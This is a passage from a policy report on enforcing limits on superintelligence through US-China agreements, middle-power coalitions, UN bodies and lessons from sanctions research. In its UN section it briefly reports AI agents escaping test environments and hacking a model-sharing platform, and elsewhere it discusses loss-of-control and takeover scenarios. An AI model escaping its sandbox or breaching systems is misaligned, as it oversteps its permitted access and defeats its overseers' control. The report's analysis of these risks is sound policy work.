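Other states would have much less room to refuse. In the earlier example, American chips were worth 100 units to a country and its best alternative was worth 70, so the United States could extract concessions worth up to 30. If that alternative was mainly Chinese chips and China also refused to sell, the best remaining option might be worth only 10, and the two powers together could demand concessions worth up to 90. When the United States threatened South Korea in 1975, South Korea could at least discuss French reactors, but a country facing a joint refusal would have no comparable supplier.

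The draft requires American and Chinese approval for each run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. This would make a limit easier to enforce but also easier to abuse, because the draft does not list the grounds on which inspectors may refuse. A well-funded university laboratory owns a cluster of about 16 H100s. A university in Brazil could lose months of research because of a trade dispute between Brazil and the United States, and Brazil's government would have no vote on the body that heard its complaint. Members are normally allowed to buy chips, which gives them some protection, more than Belfield's or O'Keefe's proposals guarantee. But the technical body must approve each transfer, and either power can veto its decision.

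Rivalry between the United States and China might protect some states, since China could object if the United States misused an inspection, and vice versa. But the two might also trade favours, each ignoring what the other did to its neighbours. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for allies throughout the Cold War and still wrote the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together. Such worries are one reason some researchers would prefer middle powers to act as a group.

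In response to the criticism that their plan would enable authoritarianism, Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the powers it gives them to concentrate chips, monitor training and track researchers. For example, the draft would let American and Chinese officials interview former AI researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous because, if a developer succeeds in building superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They would limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, making their use public and sharing control among several states. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear sites, controls exports and conducts extensive surveillance.

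The comparison is persuasive if, without an agreement, superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and someone could control it. It is weaker if development would stall anyway, since the world would then have accepted the surveillance for little benefit. It mostly concerns the power of governments and companies over people in their own countries. Shared control, the proposed safeguard, would do little to protect other states while only the United States and China had votes.

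The draft gives its enforcers fewer privileges than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The United States and China would face the same limit on the size of new models as every other country. But they would keep their existing models, and most of those above the limit are American or Chinese. Smaller states would give up the chance to catch up with the two leaders, who would give up the chance to extend their lead.

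### What the two governments had agreed by December 2026

President Trump and President Xi met three times in 2026. After their September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not mean the talks concern a ban on superintelligence as MIRI defines it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead of China. The MIRI draft would require him to give up that lead.

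An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a prompt explanation might keep China from treating the break-in as an attack. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said the September results might already be close to the most the two governments could manage.

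In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad.

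Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

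On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them. The announcement was a change from September, but he had also told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Trump may also be less able to keep his promises to Xi because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, according to an analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

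The dialogue, the incident channel and the rule about military decisions do not limit AI development, so both countries remain free to train any model they can. The incident channel resembles an early step in MIRI's plan for reaching its agreement, in which senior officials set up secure communications and tell each other about major training runs in advance. But the United States and China have not announced any such advance notice, and neither has offered to let the other inspect its data centres or count its chips.

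## Enforcement proposals built on middle powers and the United Nations

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would decide together what every other country could do with AI. In late 2025 Alex Amadori and colleagues at Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, instead proposed a coalition of middle powers that would press both superpowers to stop developing superintelligence. Forethought, a research organisation, expects the United States to build it anyway and advises middle powers to bargain for access and protection. The UN has a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments on AI, but neither can penalise a state.

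### The Vassal's Wager

Amadori and colleagues described the problem in an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). They assume that AI will take over AI research, so whoever has the best system will also improve it fastest. They expect the superpowers to race for superintelligence unless there is an agreement. The winner could dominate everyone else permanently, a superpower falling behind could attack the leader, or the developers could lose control of their systems.

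A middle power could not win the race to superintelligence, and could hardly deter it alone. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but Amadori and colleagues consider a nuclear threat a poor deterrent here, because the red line would be vague and a government could not escalate in steps. A middle power might therefore ally with one superpower, a strategy they call the Vassal's Wager. For this to work, the superpower would have to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid war with its rival, and then respect the sovereignty of an ally that could no longer resist it. If each had an independent 70 percent chance, all four would happen about a quarter of the time.

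Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats alignment with a superpower more favourably, as one of four reasonable strategies. It describes the United Arab Emirates as a valued American partner and "not a vassal state", and argues that alignment can be the most rational choice for a country facing an acute military threat. It also warns that a junior partner has few options if its patron's priorities change. The two papers differ mainly in their forecasts of how fast AI will improve. An ally whose position weakens over decades can renegotiate or find other partners, but it might not have time if one country pulled ahead within a year or two.

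### How the coalition would apply pressure

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Amadori and colleagues, proposes an agreement that would take its limits and inspections from another agreement, such as MIRI's draft, and add a way to make other states accept them. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Members would not have to penalise anyone before then, so early members could join without provoking a superpower they were still too weak to hurt.

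Scholars disagree about which states count as middle powers, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes. The population threshold would prevent rich countries from starting the agreement by themselves. The shares below are approximate.

| Possible members | World output | World population |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada | 28% | 9% |
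| The same countries and India | 32% | 27% |
| The first group with Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria, Mexico and South Africa | 34% | 20% |

Once the agreement was in force, members would take these steps:

1. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members.
2. They would restrict imports of AI services from non-members.
3. If a state outside the inspection system pursued more dangerous research, they would tighten export controls and impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation.
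4. In extreme cases, a member could claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that the research was equivalent to an armed attack.

Trade bans against outsiders have precedents, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids its members to trade the most dangerous chemicals with states that have not joined. But the import limits, unlike the ozone treaty's trade ban, would be expensive for the members. Limits on American and Chinese AI services might help a European developer such as Mistral, but most European companies would lose access to tools that are better than those they could buy at home.

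The agreement would specify in advance which penalty each type of research triggers, and all members would impose it at the same time. A superpower would then know the penalty for each step, and Amadori and colleagues expect any retaliation to fall on the whole coalition. As membership grew, so would the disadvantages of staying outside. Eventually each superpower could isolate the other by joining, which Amadori and colleagues expect to turn the race into cooperation.

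They concede that the plan depends on timing. A superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might accept even complete isolation for a few years in return for permanent dominance, so the plan includes the right of self-defence. But few governments would accept that training an AI system amounts to an armed attack. A middle power that bombed an American or Chinese data centre would also be attacking a nuclear power, and would be much less able to withstand retaliation than either superpower would be if it attacked the other.

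### Pressing members one at a time

The agreement's members can impose penalties together, but they cannot make a superpower spread its retaliation evenly among them. Suppose ten members each value stopping a dangerous project at 5 units, and the superpower can inflict 30 units of damage in total.

| Superpower's retaliation | Cost to a targeted member | Its net result if it stays |
|---|---|---|
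| Against all ten equally | 3 | Gains 2 |
| All against one member | 30 | Loses 25 |
| All against one member, which the other nine compensate with 3 units each | 3 | Gains 2 |

The superpower might need to carry out the threat only once, because the remaining members would expect the same treatment if the first target left.

The United States is well placed to do this because its trade with any one ally matters far more to the ally than to Washington. In 2024, Canada's goods exports to the United States were worth about 18 percent of Canadian output, while American exports to Canada were worth about 1 percent of American output. Washington could also offer rewards, such as lower tariffs or early access to a new model. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht praises the plan as honest about what stopping a superpower would take, but he thinks governments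 would never accept it. He argues that it gives members no way to back down and great rewards for defecting.

Amadori accepted that the first version of the plan had not dealt with this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. In the example, the penalty would have to exceed 25 units. The other members would have to impose it on a country that a superpower was now protecting, and would lose that country's trade. Compensation seems more practical, since it would give the targeted member a reason to stay without the others having to punish it. It would work only while the total damage stayed below 50 units, the combined value to the ten members of ending the project.

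A small state can sometimes hold out even without full compensation. In 2021 China blocked most imports from Lithuania after Taiwan opened an office there under its own name. The EU filed a WTO complaint, which it later dropped, and Taiwan offered investment. Lithuania kept the office open. But China had bought only about 1 percent of Lithuania's exports, so the case is weak evidence of what Canada or South Korea would do under American pressure.

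Amadori puts more weight on conviction. He argues that a government would be hard to bribe if it expected superintelligence to cause human extinction or to leave its country at the mercy of an all-powerful United States, because no trade deal would be worth that outcome. He is right about such a government, but to meet both thresholds, enough governments would have to hold this view and keep holding it after elections, including India or several large developing countries. Chatham House observes that many developing countries put access to AI infrastructure and computing power ahead of regulation.

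### What the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control

The coalition's best bargaining assets are in the chip supply chain.

| Country | What its companies supply | Main alternative | Why withholding it would be risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | All the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits | None | The machines contain essential American parts |
| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking, and the machines that apply them | A few smaller suppliers | Japan relies on American military protection |
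| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Micron, an American company | South Korea relies on American troops and trade |
| Taiwan | Most advanced AI chips | TSMC's factories in Arizona, Samsung and Intel | Taiwan relies on American arms against China |

Dylan, who formerly led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the Dutch case in *Challenges to Chokepoints* by interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials about the talks over ASML's sales to China between 2022 and 2024. ASML has no competitor in EUV machines, so if any company could give a middle power leverage, it should be ASML. There were signs that it did. American officials described their own controls of October 2022 as a "down payment" to win Dutch support, and ASML kept shipping machines to China for months after the Dutch agreed to restrict sales.

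The interviews suggest that fear of Dutch retaliation did not hold the United States back. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch controls in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of ASML's licences after the Americans complained about the volume of shipments. The United States could have claimed control over the machines from the start under its foreign direct product rule, but officials said they held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to work with allies instead of coercing them. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay. They were speaking with hindsight and had some reason to play down the pressure they had felt, but the Dutch government never openly threatened to withhold anything.

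Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it holds an asset the leading power cannot easily replace, losing that asset would hurt the leading power more than withholding it would hurt the middle power, and the middle power can survive retaliation long enough to matter. The Netherlands meets only the first condition, since ASML needs American parts and the United States could also retaliate through finance or defence.

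A coalition would be harder to replace than a single country, because the United States would have to find substitutes for several stages of production at once. If the Dutch withheld machines and the Americans withheld the parts for them, advanced chip production would slow down everywhere. That would serve a coalition trying to stop superintelligence, though not a single country bargaining for concessions. Using this leverage would still do enormous damage to the coalition's members. Leicht calls it "economically suicidal", and Taiwan would be cutting off the only power likely to defend it against China.

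A cut-off would also take effect slowly, because it would block the construction of new data centres but not training runs on existing chips. In their earlier paper, Amadori and colleagues expect that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes, but predict that the superpowers would build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". Even the threat of a cut-off could lead them to do so sooner. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers, according to the Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge.

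According to Brookings, an American research institution, Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology and market size to keep some independence in AI. The institution identifies robotics and industrial AI as their best opportunity, because their factories and production data still matter there. These assets would help them bargain over prices and access, but would do little to stop a training run in the United States.

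### Forethought's plan to bargain for access

Forethought expects that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that the United States could come to produce nearly everything the world consumes. Its advice is mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It says they should help the United States compete with China and, in return, insist on continued access to frontier AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces.

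Access to US AI models might be enough to keep middle powers rich. AI creates value only in combination with things like factories, skilled workers and established brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI added 100 units to the world economy, AI companies kept 20, and owners outside the United States received 60 percent of the rest, 48 units would go abroad. This calculation assumes that AI companies compete on price, that robots don't soon replace the factories and workers, and that the US government lets foreigners keep using the models.

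Forethought suggests that middle powers secure that access by hosting secure data centres in return for guarantees, buying large stakes in AI companies, and adopting AI so widely that cutting them off would cost the companies a lot of revenue. But the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that a company's commercial interest in serving foreigners offers limited protection.

The main threat in Forethought's plan is to supply chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Forethought admits this is far outside what governments would now consider. The plan also faces the same obstacle the Dutch did, because a government that defied American export rules would lose American parts and probably American protection. Marks's *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* argues that middle powers have some choice between the United States and China, but concedes that China is not a reliable substitute for American security.

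Forethought's most drastic suggestion is to give allies a way to disable or destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. They could then punish a broken promise even after the United States had become far stronger than them. The United States would be hard to persuade, since it would be giving foreign governments the power to wreck its most valuable industry over a commercial dispute.

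If economic leverage failed, middle powers would ask the United States to design its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Unlike the other proposals, which restrain states that break rules, this one would restrain the state best able to enforce them. The United States might give up little by agreeing, because it could still grow as rich as it liked. In return, its allies would keep cooperating and would have less reason to sabotage its data centres.

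Forethought itself doubts that such a promise could bind the United States. The American government could retrain the system, switch it off or build another. To rule out all three, it would have to permanently hand political and military power to AI, which many Americans would consider insane. Foreign governments could not verify the arrangement by inspecting a training run, because they would have to judge whether people with other AI systems could overpower the first one. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

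Forethought recommends that allies press for smaller commitments now, while they still have something to bargain with. They could ask to see the written rules for how powerful AI systems in the US government should behave, and argue that military AI should obey international law. Written rules would not prove how a system behaves, but allied experts could check the rules for exceptions and test the systems their own forces use.

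### What the UN can do about AI

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI in August 2025. According to Fudan University, the panel compiles scattered research into a factual baseline for all countries, and the Dialogue lets the 193 member states discuss it with companies and researchers.

| Body | What it has done | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Published a preliminary report in July 2026 | Inspect data centres or demand company records |
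| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027 | Adopt binding rules |
| Security Council | Held debates on AI risks in September and November 2026 | Act against the wishes of a permanent member |

The UN says the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. Their report warned that safeguards are not keeping up with the technology, according to a summary by IISD, a Canadian research institute. The panel's co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, present the report as evidence for every government to use, including those without their own AI developers, according to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The panel will publish its next annual report in time for the New York meeting.

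In September the panel also described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speakers in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier.

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Council acted on similar grounds in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt laws to keep terrorists from obtaining nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States and China could support a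 similar requirement for governments to keep powerful AI systems from criminals, without accepting any limit on their own systems.

The Council has not gone that far. Latvia, which chaired it in November, said it would leave global AI rules to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. The Assembly can only recommend such rules. Latvia and Greece did set up an informal expert group on emerging threats. At the Council's debate on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for common safety baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of checking risks, and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

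### The American objection and China's organisation

The United States opposes giving the UN authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier he had rejected centralised international control of AI and argued that countries would benefit more from independence than from bureaucratic management. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

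The American position has a practical basis. Chatham House points out that the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself. It would gain little by letting other countries vote on those rules. UN bodies that work by consensus also tend to adopt only what the least willing member will accept. But the United States does not object to AI rules with worldwide reach when it writes them. Its November rule on remote access covers data centres in Malaysia and Brazil, though neither country voted on it.

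China supports a larger role for the UN and has also founded its own organisation. *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026) reports that China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and that 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia. President Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Guterres attended and told the audience that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI for everyone.

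Xinhua reports that WAICO aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and to promote its development. These aims include no inspections or penalties, so WAICO doesn't yet offer a way to enforce a limit. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, thinks China uses international bodies to promote its own standards, open-source AI and companies. China supports international governance, but Chatham House judges that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods.

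WAICO could still affect enforcement by others. If China used it to offer members chips and models, an American threat to cut them off would be weaker. Members that came to depend on Chinese systems would be exposed to Chinese pressure. Indonesia, a founding member, already needs American permission to import advanced chips, so it has reason to want a second supplier.

### Why bodies without penalties could matter

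Leicht sees little point in pursuing AI limits through the UN, because the UN has no real power over an issue if a major state objects. It can't impose penalties in that case, but the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the UN's aviation agency influence governments without being able to punish them, because banks and other governments act on their standards. A UN standard for testing frontier AI could work the same way if the countries that control chips or large markets made access to them depend on meeting it.

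Enforcement also requires some agreement on facts. Chatham House argues that enforcement becomes impossible "when compliance itself is continually contested", and that agreements need a shared assessment of the risks. Governments that disagree about whether a kind of AI system is dangerous will not agree on limits for it or on how serious a violation is. A panel with members from every region can help, since both superpowers and their allies would find its conclusions harder to dismiss as a rival's propaganda. When the panel published its first report, Guterres said governments could "no longer say we did not know" (UN (2026)).

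Scientific agreement would not settle a dispute over what a particular state had done. The panel can explain how much computing power a dangerous system might need, but it cannot find out whether a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia has used that much. North Korea and Russia both dismissed detailed evidence of sanctions violations, and a government accused of secret AI training could do the same.

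Chatham House expects lasting international rules on AI to emerge only after a crisis makes inaction more damaging than coordination. An existing panel and common testing methods could then save governments months of argument about what had happened and what to measure. Governments would still have to decide who would inspect developers and who would penalise a state that refused.

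## What the cases share and what larger studies of sanctions add

The historical cases differ in who found the violation, who chose the penalty, and who besides the punished government was hurt by it. They also differ in how much power the enforcers kept afterwards.

| Case | Who detected the violation | Who decided on the penalty | Who else paid | Did the target comply? | Leverage that remained |
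|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1974–76 | United States, Canada, France | United States | Foreign suppliers that lost sales | Yes, though some research continued | American veto over reprocessing |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | IAEA, then a CIA informant | United States | Almost nobody | Only after a second attempt | American and IAEA restrictions |
| Iraq, 1990–2003 | UN and IAEA inspectors | Security Council, then the United States and Britain | Iraqi civilians, coalition forces | Largely, but it could not prove it | Ended with the invasion |
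| North Korea, since 2006 | IAEA, then governments and UN experts | Security Council | Chinese and Russian trading partners | No | Sanctions that China and Russia barely apply |
| Iran, 2006–15 | IAEA inspectors | Security Council, United States, EU | Oil buyers, European companies | Yes, under a negotiated deal | American power over foreign banks |
| Iran, since 2018 | Nobody at first, since Iran was complying | United States | European companies | No lasting deal | The same power, used more widely |
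| Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, 1985–88 | A trading-company employee | United States | American customers | Japan tightened its controls | Import bans that ended after three years |
| Russia under the ozone treaty, 1995–2000 | Russia reported itself | The treaty's members | Donor countries | Yes, five years late | None |
| China under the ozone treaty, 2018–19 | Scientists and campaigners | Nobody imposed a penalty | Nobody | Yes | None |
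| Countries on FATF's lists | Evaluators from other governments | FATF's members | Banks and investors | They usually changed their laws | Ends when a country finishes its plan |
| China under chip controls, since 2022 | No agreement to violate | United States | American and allied chip companies | Nothing to comply with | American control over third countries' chips |

The states that chose the penalties seldom found the violations by themselves. They relied on reactor suppliers, inspectors, a Taiwanese engineer and an employee of a trading company.

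Most targets that complied depended on the state or group punishing them and gave up something they could do without. Iraq is an exception because it gave up weapons it valued, though only after losing a war. Taiwan is a partial exception because its dependence did not prevent a second attempt. Pakistan also depended on the United States but is missing from the table because American governments chose to overlook its programme for most of the 1980s.

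The enforcer's leverage ended where a rule stated how the target could escape the penalty and several governments judged whether it had met those terms, as with FATF and the ozone treaty. Leverage lasted where it came from the enforcer's own laws or from permission the target still needed. The Iraq case shows that written terms alone are not enough to end leverage, because the United States could veto the promised end of the sanctions.

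Eleven prominent cases cannot show how often penalties work. Researchers have tried to answer that by collecting every episode they could find.

### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000 and found that sanctions helped achieve their aim in about a third. Many later studies use the 1990 edition, which counted 40 successes in 115 episodes. It scored the outcome and the contribution of sanctions from 1 to 4 each, and counted an episode as a success if the product was at least 9. A partly successful outcome with a modest contribution from sanctions (3 × 3 = 9) therefore counted as a success, while an episode in which the target fully met the demand but sanctions made only a minor contribution (4 × 2 = 8) did not.

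Some governments impose sanctions mainly to satisfy public anger, as the United States did after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, the scale does not count satisfying public anger as success, so symbolic sanctions lower the success rate.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes under a stricter test, and only five passed. The test required that the target concede a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and that there be no more credible explanation for the concession.

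| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Rhodesia, where guerrillas defeated white rule |
| The target made no real concession | 8 | Taiwan, which kept reprocessing after its promise of 1976 |
| The dispute was purely commercial | 6 | Peru, over compensation for seized property |
| The evidence cannot settle it | 3 | The Netherlands, which faced both an American threat and defeat in Indonesia |
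| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | South Korea, which cancelled its reprocessing plant |

The five successes make up 4 percent of the 115 episodes, or 6 percent of the 85 that Pape accepts as economic sanctions. Three of the five were over what he calls trivial issues, such as where Canada would put its embassy in Israel. He is unsure why South Korea gave way, and credits sanctions because no firm documents support another explanation.

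Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, disputed the recount in the same journal, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the gap arises because the original study measures whether sanctions contributed to a result, while Pape asks whether they achieved it without force. Pape's test suits a proposal that relies on trade penalties alone, such as Belfield's, while the original study's looser test suits MIRI's draft treaty, which would combine trade penalties with a threat of force.

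The Taiwan case also shows that whether a case counts as a success depends heavily on when the outcome is judged. Taiwan broke its 1976 promise, which makes the case a failure at that point, but it is arguably a success in the long run because Taiwan never built a bomb.

The 2007 edition is more useful for its evidence on when sanctions succeed than for its overall success rate. It compares episodes by what the sanctioning state, or sender, wanted and by how friendly the two governments were beforehand.

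| Goal | Friendly relations | Neutral relations | Hostile relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| Major change of policy | 56% | 29% | 0% |
| All goals, including regime change and military aims | 46% | 33% | 19% |

Friendly governments have more trade and aid to lose, and worry less that a concession will weaken them in the next dispute. Seven of the nine successes against hostile governments also involved military force or the threat of it. The contrast between South Korea and North Korea fits this pattern. Nuclear nonproliferation is classed as a modest goal in the data, which fits a country that is trying to buy a reprocessing plant better than one that already has a bomb. By the same logic, making a friendly importer of chips license its data centres would be a modest goal, while making a hostile power abandon its most advanced AI project would be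 a major one. No attempt of that kind in the data succeeded.

The studies reach different conclusions about whether greater economic damage brings more concessions. Excluding Iraq, an extreme case, Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national income, compared with 1.6 percent for failed ones. Pape found no significant relationship in his corrected data, and pointed out that Iraq had lost nearly half its income without conceding. He argues that nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, and that rulers can shift the losses onto groups that do not support them.

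Elliott cautions in *Economic Sanctions and US Power* that the cases differ greatly and that the statistical models leave out much of what drives foreign policy. The percentages are therefore better for comparing kinds of dispute than for predicting how the next one will turn out.

### Threats that work before anyone imposes sanctions

Both counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments imposed, so they miss most of the targets that gave in when threatened. Miller found this selection effect in nuclear programmes, and Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, looked for it in other disputes.

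He starts from a simple bargaining game. The sender makes a threat, the target complies or refuses, and if the target refuses, the sender imposes sanctions or backs down. Sanctions cost both sides money, so if each knew exactly what the other would do and they could divide the disputed issue, they would settle at once. The sender would make only threats that worked and would never impose sanctions. Governments do impose them because they misjudge each other's resolve, because some demands allow no compromise, or because the target fears that one concession will invite more demands.

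Threats over security are often secret, so he tested the idea on 195 American disputes over trade barriers, workers' rights and environmental protection. American law requires officials to announce many of these threats formally, which makes them easier to count.

| Subject | Success when the United States only threatened | Success when it imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 56% of 71 | 33% of 15 |
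| Workers' rights | 58% of 26 | 0% of 7 |
| Environment | 92% of 38 | 53% of 38 |
| All | 67% of 135 | 42% of 60 |

The success rate is 59 percent across all 195 disputes, but counting only imposed sanctions would lower it to 42 percent. This bias could be larger in the 1990 data, since only five of its episodes ended at the threat. South Korea was one of the five, and four of them were originally scored as complete successes.

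The finding does not fully apply to AI. Governments do not go to war over fishing nets, and they lose little by giving way on them. Drezner replies that higher stakes would make both threats and sanctions less successful without changing which works more often. That seems right, but it also means that his 67 percent is a poor guide to how often a threat would stop a government from building a weapon. He notes that the bias can also go in the opposite direction, because governments may not bother to threaten a state they expect to refuse.

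### Whether one sender does better than many

Several studies of the 1990 data found that successful sanctions had less international cooperation behind them than failed ones, and none found a significant benefit from cooperation. These findings conflict with diplomats' usual assumption that more participants make sanctions stronger by leaving the target fewer places to buy and sell.

In her 1992 book *Coercive Cooperation*, Lisa Martin found that one country usually leads a sanctions effort, that it has to give something up to win the others over, and that they cooperate more when an international institution calls for sanctions. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain persuaded the other members of the European Community to ban Argentine imports, although Ireland and Italy were reluctant and later dropped out. In Martin's account, the Community helped because Britain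 could offer its partners concessions in their disputes over farm prices and Britain's budget contribution, and it would have had less to offer outside such an institution.

Martin also found that partners watch whether the leading state accepts losses itself. The Reagan administration resumed American grain sales to the Soviet Union, then in 1982 tried to stop European companies from helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. The European governments refused to cooperate, and the United States lifted its restrictions within months. By this reasoning, the sale of exemptions for chip exports to China should make Dutch and Japanese officials less willing to ask their own companies to give up sales there.

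Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, considered three possible reasons why cooperation among senders did not seem to help. Senders might seek partners mainly for the hardest disputes, a coalition might be unable to soften demands its members had struggled to agree on, or it might fall apart after imposing the sanctions.

The evidence favoured the last explanation. Cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between hostile governments, and it did not make sanctions last significantly longer. But coalitions without the backing of an international organisation won significantly smaller concessions than states acting alone, while coalitions with that backing did much better. The following scores, calculated from his estimates, compare each coalition with a state acting alone without an organisation's support, other conditions being equal. A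 positive score means larger concessions are more likely.

| Cooperation with the main sender | No organisation's backing | An organisation's backing |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Modest | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Significant | −1.8 | +0.5 |

The right-hand column is less certain than the middle one, because only 24 episodes had an organisation's support. Taken at face value, the numbers suggest that an organisation's endorsement has little effect unless many states then act on it.

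The target's economic losses rose with cooperation whether or not an organisation was involved, so smuggling and free-riding do not explain why coalitions without one got poor results. Wider coalitions without an organisation hurt their targets more but got less from them. Drezner argues that the target waits because it expects a member to drop out and others to follow. An organisation reassures each member that the rest will stay, gives its government an answer to exporters at home, and can compensate it for losses. He cites NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, where a senior Yugoslav official said his government had expected the alliance to split within weeks.

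A possible objection is that organisations endorse only sanctions the great powers already agree on, and that this agreement, rather than the endorsement, makes the sanctions succeed. Drezner's data count partly against this. Organisations were more likely to back sanctions when the target was receiving outside help, which should make success harder. But he had no direct measure of how far the great powers agreed, so the objection still has force. The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea were strongest when China and Russia supported them, and the Council could not make either country maintain its support.

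### What newer data show

The older data end in 1990 and include few threats. *Initiation of Sanctions Cases, 1945-2005*, by Morgan, Bapat and colleagues, presents a larger dataset that records threats as well as sanctions. *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) used an earlier version of that dataset and found that multilateral sanctions work more often than unilateral ones after all. The advantage depends on how many issues are in dispute and whether an institution is involved.

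A target can divide a coalition more easily when it makes several demands instead of one, because the members may rank the demands differently. Suppose three states require a country to admit AI inspectors, lower its tariffs and release a prisoner. The country could release the prisoner to satisfy one state and cut tariffs to satisfy another, and still keep the inspectors out. An institution reduces this danger by committing the coalition to a fixed set of demands. In later tests of the same collection, an institution's involvement and severe costs to the target improved the chance of success both when senders threatened sanctions and after they imposed them.

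The two sets of results conflict about coalitions in general but agree about institutions. The newer data include many threats and commercial disputes, so they may reflect ordinary diplomacy better than they reflect attempts to stop a weapon.

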